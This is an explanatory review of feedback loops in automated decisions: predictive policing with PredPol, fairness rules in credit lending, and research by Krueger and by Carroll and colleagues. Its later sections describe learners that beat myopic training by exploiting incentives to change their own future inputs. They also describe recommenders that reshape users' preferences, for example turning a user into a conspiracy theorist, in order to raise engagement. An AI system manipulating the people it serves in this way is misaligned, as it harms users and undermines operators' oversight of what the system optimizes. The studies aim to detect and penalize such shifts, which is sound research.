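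A 2022 simulation by another team, described in the same source, did compare results with and without feedback. When police went to the ten top-ranked areas, PredPol turned randomly scattered crimes into clear hot spots within 48 days. Without the feedback, no hot spots formed.

The Baltimore simulation also treats the recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, gives every neighborhood the same reporting rate, and assumes that patrols don't deter crime. Deterrence could slow the loop, because a burglary that a patrol prevents adds no record to the data.

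### Why police forces dropped the software

Motherboard's *Minority Retort* cites a 2014 survey in which 38% of American police departments said they were already using predictive policing, and 70% expected to adopt it within two to five years. But in the San Francisco Bay Area, Milpitas stopped working with PredPol that year, Richmond later canceled its contract, and Oakland decided against using the technology. Officials there doubted that predicting crime would help them prevent it.

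They had some reason for doubt. In the Los Angeles trial, at the average patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts'. Only the 7.4% fall was statistically significant, and the difference between the two was too uncertain to show that the algorithm worked better. Isaac also cites a randomized trial of a different system in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no significant change in property crime.

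Some officers disliked the software too. In Burbank, California, they had to spend 45 minutes in each of three boxes, and they complained that it sent them to obvious places such as shopping centers. It also sent them to a police station, apparently because people had gone there to report crimes. Burbank's police chief kept the software despite the complaints.

The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in April 2020. The chief cited budget pressure during the pandemic. Santa Cruz, where the company was based, banned predictive policing two months later, and concern about racial bias was central to that decision. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023.

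Predictive policing has continued since the company closed. Semsar and colleagues write that Baltimore began using predictive tools around 2018 and now uses more AI in law enforcement than before. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not generally cover forecasts about places, so it largely excludes the kind of loop described here.

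Neither the Los Angeles trial nor the simulations measured a runaway loop in a live deployment. Semsar and colleagues note that few studies have examined how bias develops over time in real use. The Markup says there are few independent reviews because companies refuse to release their raw data.

To measure a feedback loop, a police force would have to assign some districts to the software and others to a fixed patrol plan for several years, and keep the two groups' records separate. It would also need an independent measure of crime, such as a survey of victims, to tell whether patrols were going where crime occurred or where earlier patrols had found it. So far, the evidence for a severe loop comes from mathematics and simulation, though there is real-world evidence for one link in it, that enforcement affects what police record.

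### What police could have known in 2011

The problem with the records was already known when the Los Angeles trial began. Isaac cites a 1936 study by Robison, which found that arrest figures for juvenile delinquency in New York reflected how the justice system treated different children. Harcourt described the mechanism in 2007, and a police force could have predicted from his argument that patrols guided by their own discoveries would concentrate too heavily wherever they had already found the most crime. Forecasting mainly reported crimes limited this risk in Los Angeles, whether or not that was the intention.

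The size of the effect was harder to predict, because it depends on how many records come from patrols, how long the software keeps using them, and how much crime patrols deter. The Baltimore results show that no one could have derived the racial direction from the general argument either. But a department could have made a rough estimate by counting the discovered incidents in its own database. The theorem that Ensign and colleagues used to solve the urn model dates from 2010. Semsar and colleagues recommend that cities run simulations on local data before deploying such tools, but they published their Baltimore simulation when the city had already been using predictive policing for about eight years.

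## Lending models, 2018–2026: decisions that change the borrower

A borrower's credit score goes up if she repays a loan and down if she defaults. Other lenders then see the new score, so the rule that decides who gets a loan this year affects who qualifies next year. This would happen even if a lender had complete data, including how every refused applicant would have repaid.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) used a model of a single round of lending to test whether a lending system that treats two groups equally also protects the worse-off group over time, as many researchers had assumed.

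### When a loan raises a borrower's score

Let ρ(x) be the chance that a borrower with score x repays, c₊ the change in her score if she does, and c₋ the change if she defaults. The expected change from giving her a loan is

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

Liu and colleagues set c₊, the change in a borrower's credit score after repayment, at 75 points and c₋, the change after default, at −150. If ρ is the chance of repayment, the expected change is 225ρ − 150 points, which is zero when ρ is two thirds. A borrower with a 90% chance of repaying gains 52.5 points on average. One with a 60% chance will probably repay, but her expected change is −15 points, because a default lowers her score by twice as much as a repayment raises it.

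For a whole group, the change in the average score is

Δμ = Σ π(x)τ(x)Δ(x)

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x and τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan. The sum runs over all scores. The group improves if Δμ is positive, stagnates if it is zero and declines if it is negative. Refused applicants add nothing to the sum, because the model leaves their scores unchanged.

The bank also has a break-even point. If it loses $4 on a default for every $1 it earns on a repaid loan, it needs a repayment chance above 80% to profit. If it loses $10, it needs about 91%. Both are well above the two-thirds chance at which a borrower's score is expected to stay the same, so a bank that considers only the profit on each loan will lend only to people whose scores it would expect to rise. Liu and colleagues prove that such a bank never lowers a group's average score, provided that the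 ratio of the loss from a default to the gain from a repayment is higher for the bank than for the borrower.

This protection comes from the size of the bank's losses on defaults, not from concern for borrowers. A lender that recovered most of its money from defaulters, for example by seizing collateral, might lose only $1 on a default for every $1 it earned on a repaid loan. It would then lend to anyone with a repayment chance above 50%, including people with a 60% chance, whose scores would fall on average.

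### How equal lending rates can backfire

Liu and colleagues compared a bank free to maximize profit with banks that had to follow one of two fairness rules. Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. Equality of opportunity requires it to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay.

The first rule can go wrong, as an invented example shows. A bank has 100 applicants, and it earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $400 on each default.

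| Applicants | Chance of repayment | Expected score change per loan | Bank's expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | +52.5 | +$50 |
| 30 | 70% | +7.5 | −$50 |
| 50 | 40% | −60 | −$200 |

Without a fairness rule, the bank lends only to the top 20, and the group's average score rises by 10.5 points. If it also lent to the middle 30, the average would rise by 12.75 points. These 30 people would benefit from loans that lose the bank money, so a rule that made the bank slightly more generous would help the group.

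Suppose that a second group is much larger and that the bank can lend profitably to 80% of it. If the law requires equal lending rates, turning away good customers in the large group costs the bank more than making bad loans to the small one, so it lends to 80% of both. In the small group, 30 of the new borrowers have only a 40% chance of repaying, and the group's average score falls by 5.25 points. The bank's $1,000 profit on the small group becomes a $6,500 loss.

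The danger is greatest when the disadvantaged group is small, because losses on its loans do little to restrain the bank. Equality of opportunity often leads to more cautious lending, but Liu and colleagues found cases in which each rule did harm while the other did good. Equality of opportunity can also make a bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule. This can happen when a few strong applicants account for most of the group's likely repayers. The bank may already accept a larger share of likely repayers from this group than from the other, so equalizing the shares means refusing some of them.

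### The FICO simulation

Liu and colleagues tested whether any of this could happen with realistic scores, using a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 that the Federal Reserve had compiled for its report to Congress. The data showed how scores were distributed among Black and white consumers, and how often people with each score later fell at least 90 days behind on a debt.

When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repayment, equal lending rates lowered the expected average score of the Black group. Equality of opportunity and plain profit maximization raised it by similar amounts. When the bank lost ten times as much, none of the rules lowered the average. A bank that loses more on defaults lends less to everyone, so it can equalize its lending rates without making as many risky loans.

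A standard fairness check on the day the bank adopted the rule would have shown equal lending rates in both cases. The check doesn't include the bank's loss ratio or the effect of a default on the borrower, which together determine whether the rule does harm.

This simulation uses real scores and repayment rates, but it assumes the gain of 75 points and the loss of 150. It also assumes that the bank knows each applicant's chance of repayment. If the bank underestimates a group, as the lender did with Group A in the earlier example, it lends the group too little to begin with. Liu and colleagues show that a fairness rule is then more likely to help.

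They also suggest a more direct remedy: the bank chooses the rule that most improves the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the invented example, the bank would lend to the first 50 people, at a cost of $1,500. But this requires a good forecast of how loans affect borrowers, and a bank that measures success one loan at a time has little reason to make one.

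### Why a stable model can still do harm

Liu and colleagues studied one round of lending, but banks refit their models as new repayment records arrive. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, with Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, published the theory of performative prediction, which describes what happens when models are repeatedly retrained in this way.

Under the condition given earlier, repeated retraining settles at a stable point. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that retraining is not guaranteed to settle if the data respond too strongly or the error measure isn't smooth and curved enough.

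Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable model need not be the best one, and the same arithmetic applies to borrowers. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of strong and weak borrowers. If its predictions had no effect, 70% of the strong borrowers and 30% of the weak ones would repay. The bank's model predicts a repayment rate of 50% + θ for strong borrowers and 50% − θ for weak ones. The bank gives better terms to people it expects to repay, which raises the strong borrowers' actual rate by 0.2θ and lowers the weak borrowers' rate by the same amount.

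A bank that starts with θ = 0 observes rates of 70% and 30%, so it sets θ to 20 percentage points. The new terms change the rates to 74% and 26%. After the bank retrains the model, they become 74.8% and 25.2%. The process settles at 75% and 25%, where the predictions match the outcomes exactly, so an auditor who checked the model against the bank's records would find no error for either group. But weak borrowers now default more often than they would have without the model, and the auditor couldn't see this in the records because they include no borrowers unaffected by the model.

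The model with the lowest average squared error does even more harm. It sets θ to 33.3 points and predicts rates of 83.3% and 16.7%, while the actual rates become 76.7% and 23.3%. Its predictions are too extreme, but its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the stable point. Pushing the two groups' rates further apart makes individual outcomes easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the bias adds.

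Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under conditions similar to those for convergence, every stable point lies close to the model with the lowest error. This is reassuring for a bank that wants accurate predictions, but it doesn't help weak borrowers, who in this example are worse off under both the stable model and the lowest-error model.

Perdomo and colleagues also ran a credit-scoring simulation of strategic classification, in which applicants change their recorded characteristics to get a better score. The simulation began with real data but used a formula for how people respond. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) built on this simulation and interpreted the stable model as relying less on characteristics applicants could manipulate and more on those they couldn't. Its theory guaranteed convergence for some settings and made no prediction for others. *Tight Lower Bounds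 and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) averaged 500 runs of a related simulation, each with up to 50 rounds of retraining, and found that several retraining methods ended at roughly the same stable point.

These experiments are useful checks on the mathematics, but they can't show how strongly real applicants respond, because the researchers chose the strength of that response themselves. They also leave out an important part of Liu's model, in which a borrower who defaults this year begins the next round with a lower score even if the bank's model hasn't changed.

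### Simulations over many rounds

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulated lending over many rounds to find which assumptions matter most, so that designers could concentrate on those. It built on *Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020), which had used simulations to show that checking a system at one moment can miss unfairness that develops later.

They simulated 768 versions of a lending system, using the same kind of credit data as Liu and colleagues. The bank either maximized profit or followed equality of opportunity. It lost 3 to 10 times as much on a default as it earned on a repayment. Repaying raised a borrower's score by 8 to 20 points, and defaulting lowered it by 16 to 40. Three settings controlled how randomly scores moved.

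The gap between the groups' approval rates grew by 3.2% on average over a run. In about 17% of the versions, the average increase was at least 10%. The choice of lending rule accounted for 77% of the variation in how much the gap widened. The bank's loss ratio accounted for 9%, the interaction between the two for another 9%, and the size of the default penalty for 1.4%. The gap widened less when the bank maximized profit and when it was more cautious.

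She and colleagues consider this consistent with Liu's finding that fairness rules can do long-term harm, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. In Liu's simulation, equality of opportunity did about as well as profit maximization for the Black group. The two papers also measure different things. FairSense subtracts the initial gap from the largest gap that follows, so a bank that began with a wide gap and maintained it would get a perfect result. A rule that starts with a narrow gap has more room to get worse.

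The small role of the default penalty also depends on the range tested, since the largest penalty was 40 points, while Liu had assumed 150. She and her colleagues acknowledge that they didn't validate the simulation against the real world. Direct validation would mean running every version on real applicants, which they call ethically questionable.

In a simulation in *Systemic Fairness* (2023), lenders became better at identifying good borrowers over repeated rounds, and the difference between groups in the share of good borrowers approved steadily shrank. This happened because repayment raised people's scores and default lowered them, so strong and weak applicants moved further apart and became easier to distinguish. Individuals with low scores therefore fell further behind even as the fairness measure improved.

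Two papers from 2026 add features that earlier models left out. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* models both changing scores and the missing repayment records of refused applicants. In its simulation, existing fairness-aware methods reduced unfairness in the whole population no more than PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, did. The paper's own method was as fair as a learner that could see everyone's outcomes. *Simulating Eutopia* models how lending decisions change people's wealth, and uses a process of the same type as PredPol's aftershock model to determine who applies for the next loan.

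Some researchers try to remove the short horizon itself. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes return parity, a criterion under which two groups should receive roughly equal total rewards over time, with later rewards discounted. The survey also finds that papers in this field typically propose a model of how people change, show that it produces unfairness, and offer a fairer rule. Such a rule can be no more reliable than the model used to develop it.

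### When generosity pays for itself

The models so far mostly show that well-meant rules can do harm. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) instead examines when a fairer rule would have been better for both lender and borrowers than the rule that looked optimal beforehand.

The bank in the earlier example earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default. It expects no profit from an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying, so it has no reason to prefer lending to her. But if repaying the loan would raise her credit score and make her 86% likely to repay a second one, the second loan would have an expected profit of $30. If she defaults on the first, the bank can refuse her next time and lose nothing more. The first loan therefore adds 80% of $30, or $24, in expected future profit, which the bank ignores if it considers one loan at a time.

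In 1970, Bierman and Hausman made a similar point about future lending. Valdrighi and colleagues prove a version of it for fairness. They give each lending rule a fairness weight between 0, where only the lender's losses count, and 1, where only fairness counts. They fit the rules to today's applicants, let the resulting loans change people's scores, and then apply each rule to the new population. If repaying raises scores at all, and the lender counts only gains and losses on the loans it makes, a slightly lower cut-off reduces its losses on the new population.

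The result depends on what fairness means. One version, called Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, means reducing refusals in the group that fares worst. Under it, giving fairness little or no weight is never the best choice. The egalitarian version means narrowing the gap between groups, which a lender can also do by refusing more people in the better-off group. A fairer rule then benefits both sides only if the lender gains more from the worse-off group than it loses on the better-off one.

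Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on 500,000 simulated applicants, using the Federal Reserve's credit scores. The lender lost five times as much on a default as it earned on a repayment, so it broke even at an 83% chance of repayment. A default lowered the applicant's score by 150 points, and a refusal lowered it by 50. With no weight on fairness, the cut-off score for Black applicants was about 655. The third column below gives the smallest fairness weight that no fairer rule outperformed, and the last column gives the cut-off at that weight.

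| Points gained by repaying | Repayment chance at which a loan leaves the expected score unchanged | Smallest weight not outperformed | Cut-off for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 80% | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 67% | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 50% | 0.27 | about 550 |

In each case, the lender did at least as well on the new population, refused fewer Black applicants, and left the cut-off for white applicants unchanged. The egalitarian version instead raised the white cut-off from about 600 to 700 as the fairness weight approached 0.4. The lost business outweighed the gains from lending to more Black applicants, and the lender did best when fairness had no weight.

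The table's figures for the lender cover only the new population and leave out the money it lost on the loans that changed people's scores. Those losses are close to zero for applicants just below the break-even point, but they could be substantial if the cut-off falls by 75 or 100 points. The figures for borrowers count only refusals, so a rule can appear fairer by lending to people whose scores will probably fall. When repaying earns only 37.5 points, the loans that help the borrower but that the lender would normally refuse are limited to those with an 80% to 83% chance of repayment.

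Both this paper and Liu's also allow the bank to use different cut-offs for different groups, which may be illegal in lending.

### When the lender gains from borrowers' decline

Valdrighi and colleagues found that a lender can also gain by making borrowers worse off. This happens when the lender judges its system by accuracy, so refusing someone who would have repaid counts as a mistake.

Suppose that accepting someone who defaults and refusing someone who would have repaid count as equally bad mistakes. An applicant with a 50% chance of repaying is then the hardest to classify, because either decision is wrong half the time. If the lender accepts her and she repays, her chance of repaying another loan stays at 50%. If she defaults, it falls to 20%, and the lender can refuse her next application with only a 20% chance of being wrong. On average, the lender's future error rate for such applicants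 falls from 50% to 35%, because those who defaulted are now in worse financial condition.

The simulation produced the same effect in an extreme case where repaying never raised a credit score and defaulting lowered it by 150 points. As the fairness weight increased, more Black applicants got loans, their average chance of repaying fell, and the lender's accuracy improved. When the lender instead counted only profits and losses on its loans, it gained nothing from the fall in applicants' chance of repaying.

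The choice of metric therefore matters as much as the horizon. A lender that extended its horizon by tracking accuracy over several rounds could judge these loans a success. The simulated lenders weren't optimized for this result, since Valdrighi and colleagues fitted every rule to the original applicants. Whether a learning system would learn to produce such gains depends on how its designers train it.

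### What the data support

The best-supported assumption is that people with higher credit scores are more likely to repay. The Federal Reserve's data broadly confirm it, although Valdrighi and colleagues found that repayment rates don't rise steadily across the whole scale. The same data contradict the simpler assumption that a given score predicts the same repayment rate in every group, so Liu and colleagues used separate rates for Black and white borrowers in their simulation.

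None of these papers measured how much a loan changes a borrower's score. The assumed gain from repaying ranges from 8 to 150 points, and the assumed loss from defaulting ranges from 16 to 150. Liu and colleagues assumed that a refusal leaves the score unchanged, though they noted that a denied application may lower a real score slightly. Valdrighi and colleagues assumed in their main simulations that a refusal lowers it by 50 points. These numbers determine where a loan stops helping and starts doing harm, so the models are more useful for identifying what a lender needs to measure than for predicting how many people the lender will hurt.

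The models also assume that someone whose score rises by 75 points becomes as reliable as people who already had the higher score. The Federal Reserve's data compare different people at one time, so they can't show that repaying one loan makes a person that much more reliable. If repayment improves only the borrower's record, the $24 of future value in the earlier example could disappear, because the bank would be making a second loan to someone who still has an 80% chance of repaying.

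Testing this requires following real borrowers whose scores change. Credit bureaus delete old defaults after a set number of years, which can raise a person's score overnight without changing her income, debts or habits. If lenders then offer her more credit than they offer similar people whose defaults remain on file, the record itself was limiting her access. If she then repays no more often than those people do, the higher score didn't make her a safer borrower, and models that predict repayment from the score would overestimate her chance of repaying. Repaying a loan might still change someone in ways that a deletion doesn't, so a full test would also need to compare applicants just above a lender's cut-off with those just below it over several years.

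## Auto-induced distributional shift, 2020–2024: when a short-sighted learner acts as if it looked ahead

The simulated lenders that gained from borrowers' defaults never learned to seek that gain. Krueger and colleagues studied when a learning system would learn to seek such gains. They built small artificial environments in which a learner could improve its score by changing what it would later have to predict, and trained learners that should have ignored the opportunity.

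### Changing the audience or changing its tastes

Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. A model trained on summer data to predict car crashes will face different conditions when it snows, but this is not ADS because the model does not cause the snow.

Auto-induced distributional shift can change who uses a system, which statisticians call covariate shift, or what a given user wants, which they call concept shift. Covariate shift occurs, for example, when moderate readers leave an inflammatory news site. For concept shift, Krueger and colleagues cite research in which exposure to a fake news story made people more likely to think it accurate, and presumably more interested in similar stories. Both kinds of shift can raise the share of clicks that go to inflammatory articles. An operator can tell them apart by following the same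 accounts over time, but not by looking only at total clicks.

Auto-induced distributional shift can be harmless, and it is the whole purpose of some systems, such as collision alarms. Similar feedback can also do harm. One medical model predicted a lower pneumonia risk for patients with asthma, but their risk was low because doctors already treated them more aggressively. A hospital that gave them less care because of the model's prediction would take away the treatment that kept their risk low.

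Even when training reveals an incentive to cause ADS, a learner may not act on it. The learner may be too small, have trained too little, or be able to gain more in other ways. A larger version of a recommender might drive users away even if the current one doesn't. To avoid this ambiguity, Krueger and colleagues made their test environments so simple that a learner should act on any incentive the training reveals. They called these environments unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code.

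### Two unit tests

In the prediction test, the learner guesses two random numbers at each step, and its penalty is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step, which makes it perfectly predictable.

Suppose that each number normally has a variance of 1. A learner that always guesses zero for both has an expected error of 2 per step. A learner that always guesses just over 0.5 for the controlling number has an expected error of about 1.25 on that number and zero on the other. Its total error is lower, even though it predicts the controlling number less accurately. Training on the current step's error should discourage this strategy, because the extra error of 0.25 comes immediately and the saving comes one step later. A learner fails the test to the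 extent that it guesses above 0.5.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, the learner plays against its own previous action.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the learner's current reward by 1/2 and lowers its next reward by 1, whatever it did last time. Always defecting therefore earns −1/2 a step, while always cooperating earns 0. Cooperating is worthwhile if the discount factor is above 0.5. A myopic learner, with a discount factor of zero, should defect.

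In this test, the designers want the learner to defect, because cooperating means giving up immediate reward for a later one. A learner that optimizes only for immediate reward has nothing to gain by changing its future inputs, so some researchers have proposed myopic training as a safety measure.

### Copying the best performers

Conventional learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After each fixed interval, an outer loop ranked the learners by their reward on the interval's last step, overwrote the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusted settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trained only on its immediate reward.

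With this addition, learners often failed. They failed more often in large populations, which are more likely to contain a learner that cooperates by chance, and with short intervals, which give the outer loop more opportunities to copy it. The reward had not changed, so the choice of training method alone had revealed the incentive.

One reason is that the outer loop works on a longer time scale. Suppose the interval between its updates is ten steps. At the last step, a learner that has cooperated throughout earns 0, while one that has defected throughout earns −1/2. The outer loop therefore copies the cooperator, even though it uses only the reward from that step. To isolate this mechanism, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward over the interval. Learners then acted as if they looked ahead, but only when the interval was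 longer than one step.

Population-based training produced failures even with an interval of one step, so there had to be another mechanism. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop exploits the fact that a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time too.

They illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 1/2, so the outer loop replaces one of the others with a copy of it. In the next round the copy earns 1/2, because its environment still has a cooperative past, but the original earns −1/2. From the third round, any learner that keeps defecting earns −1/2, while the three that never stopped cooperating earn 0. If no learner changes its behavior except by copying, all five are cooperating again by the sixth round.

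### Q-learning with no concern for the future

The same correlation can mislead a single learner with no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, with a discount factor of zero. Their version averages the immediate rewards that followed each action and picks the action with the higher average, except for the 10% of the time when it explores by choosing at random.

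If the learner's previous action were equally likely to be either one, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so defecting would look better. But the learner's choices come in runs. During a run of defections it repeatedly earns −1/2, and during a run of cooperation it mostly earns 0. The average for defecting can therefore fall until cooperating looks just as good. If a few random defections then earn 1/2 and make defecting look better again, the learner switches back to defecting, and the new run lowers the average again.

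In 3 of 5 experiments, the learner cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. Of 30 experiments that included those five, 10 failed. Failures persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

These failures occurred only when the researchers gave the learner one artificial memory of earning −1/2 by defecting and started the game as if it had just cooperated. Without that setup, it always learned to defect. The experiment proves that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee myopic behavior, but it gives little evidence of how often ordinary systems fail this way. The failures under population-based training are more worrying because they needed no such setup.

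### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. The learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so each leaves before it can benefit from what it did there. A learner that cooperates improves conditions for the next one to arrive, which raises a competitor's score instead of its own.

Context swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of the conventional learners. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With context swapping, no Q-learning run settled on cooperation.

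A platform could try something similar in its A/B tests. Engineers usually keep each user in the same group throughout a test, so a version that makes visiting a habit gets better results from the extra visits. If they reassigned users at random every day, that benefit would be spread across all the versions. But this would also hide the slow effects that a long test is meant to find, so they would still need a separate group of users who see the same version throughout to measure those effects.

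### The simulated news site

To see whether the problem could also arise in a recommender, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, one user arrives, the recommender puts an article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on something. The recommender is a small neural network trained to predict the click.

Two rules build ADS into the simulation. Users become more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interests them, and their interest in its topic always rises a little. Krueger and colleagues call this an extremely crude representation of reality. Because they assumed that feeds change people's tastes, the simulation can't show that real feeds do, but it can show whether a different training method makes the shift larger.

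They ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. Each trial used 20 learners, ranked by accuracy every ten steps. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, the audience and its interests changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. Within a few hundred steps, one type of user typically came to dominate the audience.

A more accurate recommender might change its users more simply because it shows them articles they like, so Krueger and colleagues compared the amount of shift at equal accuracy. Population-based training produced more shift than conventional training only when accuracy was above 60%, and less below that level. The researchers infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. If this holds more widely, testing a weak early version of a recommender could miss a problem that appears as the system improves.

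The results held for a range of settings, provided that the audience began as a fairly even mix and that its makeup changed faster than individual tastes. Context swapping didn't help. It mainly slowed learning in the trials without an outer loop, and it had no noticeable effect on the amount of shift in the trials with one. Each copy of the site starts with the same users but develops a different audience, so a recommender that has adapted to one copy may do badly in the next. Context swapping worked in environments that stayed interchangeable, but real audiences may not stay that way.

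### Long-term goals pursued one step at a time

A recommender can acquire a longer horizon without population-based training. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers a system that predicts a long-term metric for each item it could show and picks the item with the highest prediction. Its example is YouTube's use of session watch time in 2016. The system looks myopic because it chooses one item at a time and never plans a sequence.

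Let Q(s, a) be the total watch time that follows if the system shows item a to a user in state s and then keeps choosing items as it does now. Choosing the item with the highest Q produces a new system that does at least as well as the old one. The operator then retrains the predictions on data from the new system, so they now include the improved later choices. Repeating these two steps is called policy iteration, a standard reinforcement-learning method that converges on the best long-run behavior.

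In an invented example of how the horizon grows, an app shows three videos per session. Users always watch a clip for 4 minutes. They watch the first episode of a serial for 2 minutes, the second for 3 and the third for 9. The original system shows only clips, except in a few random experiments. The table gives the predicted minutes of watching from each choice to the end of the session.

| Data come from | First video | After one episode | After two episodes |
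|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | clip 12, episode 10 | clip 8, episode 7 | clip 4, episode 9 |
| First retrained system | clip 12, episode 10 | clip 8, episode 12 | clip 4, episode 9 |
| Second retrained system | clip 12, episode 14 | clip 8, episode 12 | clip 4, episode 9 |

The first retrained system shows a third episode to anyone who has already seen two. The second system also shows the second episode, because its training data include what happens after it. The third system starts every session with the serial, which raises watch time from 12 minutes to 14. It gives up 2 minutes on the first video to make the third video more valuable, although no version of the system planned ahead.

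The result depends on accurate predictions, even for choices the current system rarely makes. In the example, that requires records of people who saw two episodes in a row, which the original system produces only through its random experiments. The operator must also keep retraining on data from the latest version. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that good estimates are hard to get, that users and content keep changing, and that real platforms often filter and reorder the recommendations afterward. In 2024, they wrote that nobody had studied how much these complications limit a recommender's ability to influence people.

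Engineers have tested or analyzed individual steps of this process. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds an estimate of long-run conversions, such as purchases, to a recommender's usual score. It proves that making this change once can't reduce expected long-run conversions if the estimates are exact. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* reports that a single update of this kind substantially improved Spotify's podcast recommendations. It notes that repeating the update separately for each part of the system would, in theory, lead to the best possible policy. These papers support the argument for one round of retraining, but convergence over many rounds on a live platform remains a theoretical prediction.

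The long horizon also matters only if looking ahead improves results. *Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems* (2023) compared greedy recommendations with a search that considered later effects. In simulations based on three public datasets, including one from Netflix, the greedy method achieved more than 99.5% of the search's performance. On a fourth dataset, looking ahead helped slightly. The datasets record people's reviews, mostly of films, so they may not capture the habits that a daily feed can form. In offline tests for *RecoMind* (2025), a system trained to improve whole sessions outperformed one that picked the item with the highest immediate score.

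A recommender that ranks one item at a time is therefore not necessarily myopic. If it predicts only the next click, retraining alone won't extend its horizon. If it predicts watch time for the session or visits over the next month, and its operator keeps retraining it, Carroll and colleagues suggest treating the longest period its metrics cover as its effective horizon. An auditor would need to know what the system predicts, how often the operator retrains it, and how engineers choose between versions.

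### Why a shorter horizon isn't always safer

A long horizon can reward a system for changing people. Carroll and colleagues show that shortening the horizon reduces some kinds of influence but makes others worse.

In one of their examples, a system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points for the first such recommendation because Bob dislikes it, but gains 100 for each later one because his preferences have changed. Its total is zero over two steps and 100 over three. They prove a general version for simple cases in which the change is permanent. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than anything the system could get without it, causing the change is the best strategy over a long enough horizon.

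Clickbait, by contrast, increases engagement immediately but makes users lose trust in the recommendations, so a system with a one-step horizon shows it and one with a longer horizon does not. In another of the paper's examples, changing the user is the best strategy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. An engineer who lengthened the horizon from 1 step to 10 to get rid of clickbait could introduce this other kind of influence without noticing.

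### Estimating the shift before deployment

A recommender's horizon alone doesn't show how it would change its users, so a platform needs some way to estimate those changes before deploying a new one. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating them from records of earlier recommenders.

The records contain the list of items each person saw and the one they chose, but not their preferences. The researchers therefore assume a formula in which people are more likely to choose items they value more. They train a neural network to infer each person's preferences from past lists and choices, and to predict how those preferences will develop. They evaluate a new recommender by simulation. The network predicts the user's preferences, the new recommender produces a list, the simulated user picks an item,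 and the network updates its prediction. Repeating this for many users gives an estimate of how preferences would develop under the new recommender.

The method also needs a standard for judging the shift, and Carroll and colleagues use two. The first is how much people would value the recommended items under their initial preferences. The second is how much they would value those items under the preferences they would have developed by seeing random content. Carroll and colleagues call this change under random content the natural shift, although random content only roughly approximates life without a recommender. The penalized recommenders maximize the sum of these two values and ordinary engagement.

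The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. Users gradually adopted preferences that were easier to satisfy. Their choices became more predictable near certain points on the circle, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. With access to the simulated users' true behavior, the myopic and long-horizon recommenders scored as follows.

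| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by moving users to a small region of the circle. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original preferences. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

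The penalty largely prevented this, but it also cut the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%, to below that of the ordinary myopic one. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that depends on advertising probably wouldn't. The penalized recommender's high total shows that the training worked, since the researchers trained it to maximize that sum, but it doesn't show that real users would be better off.

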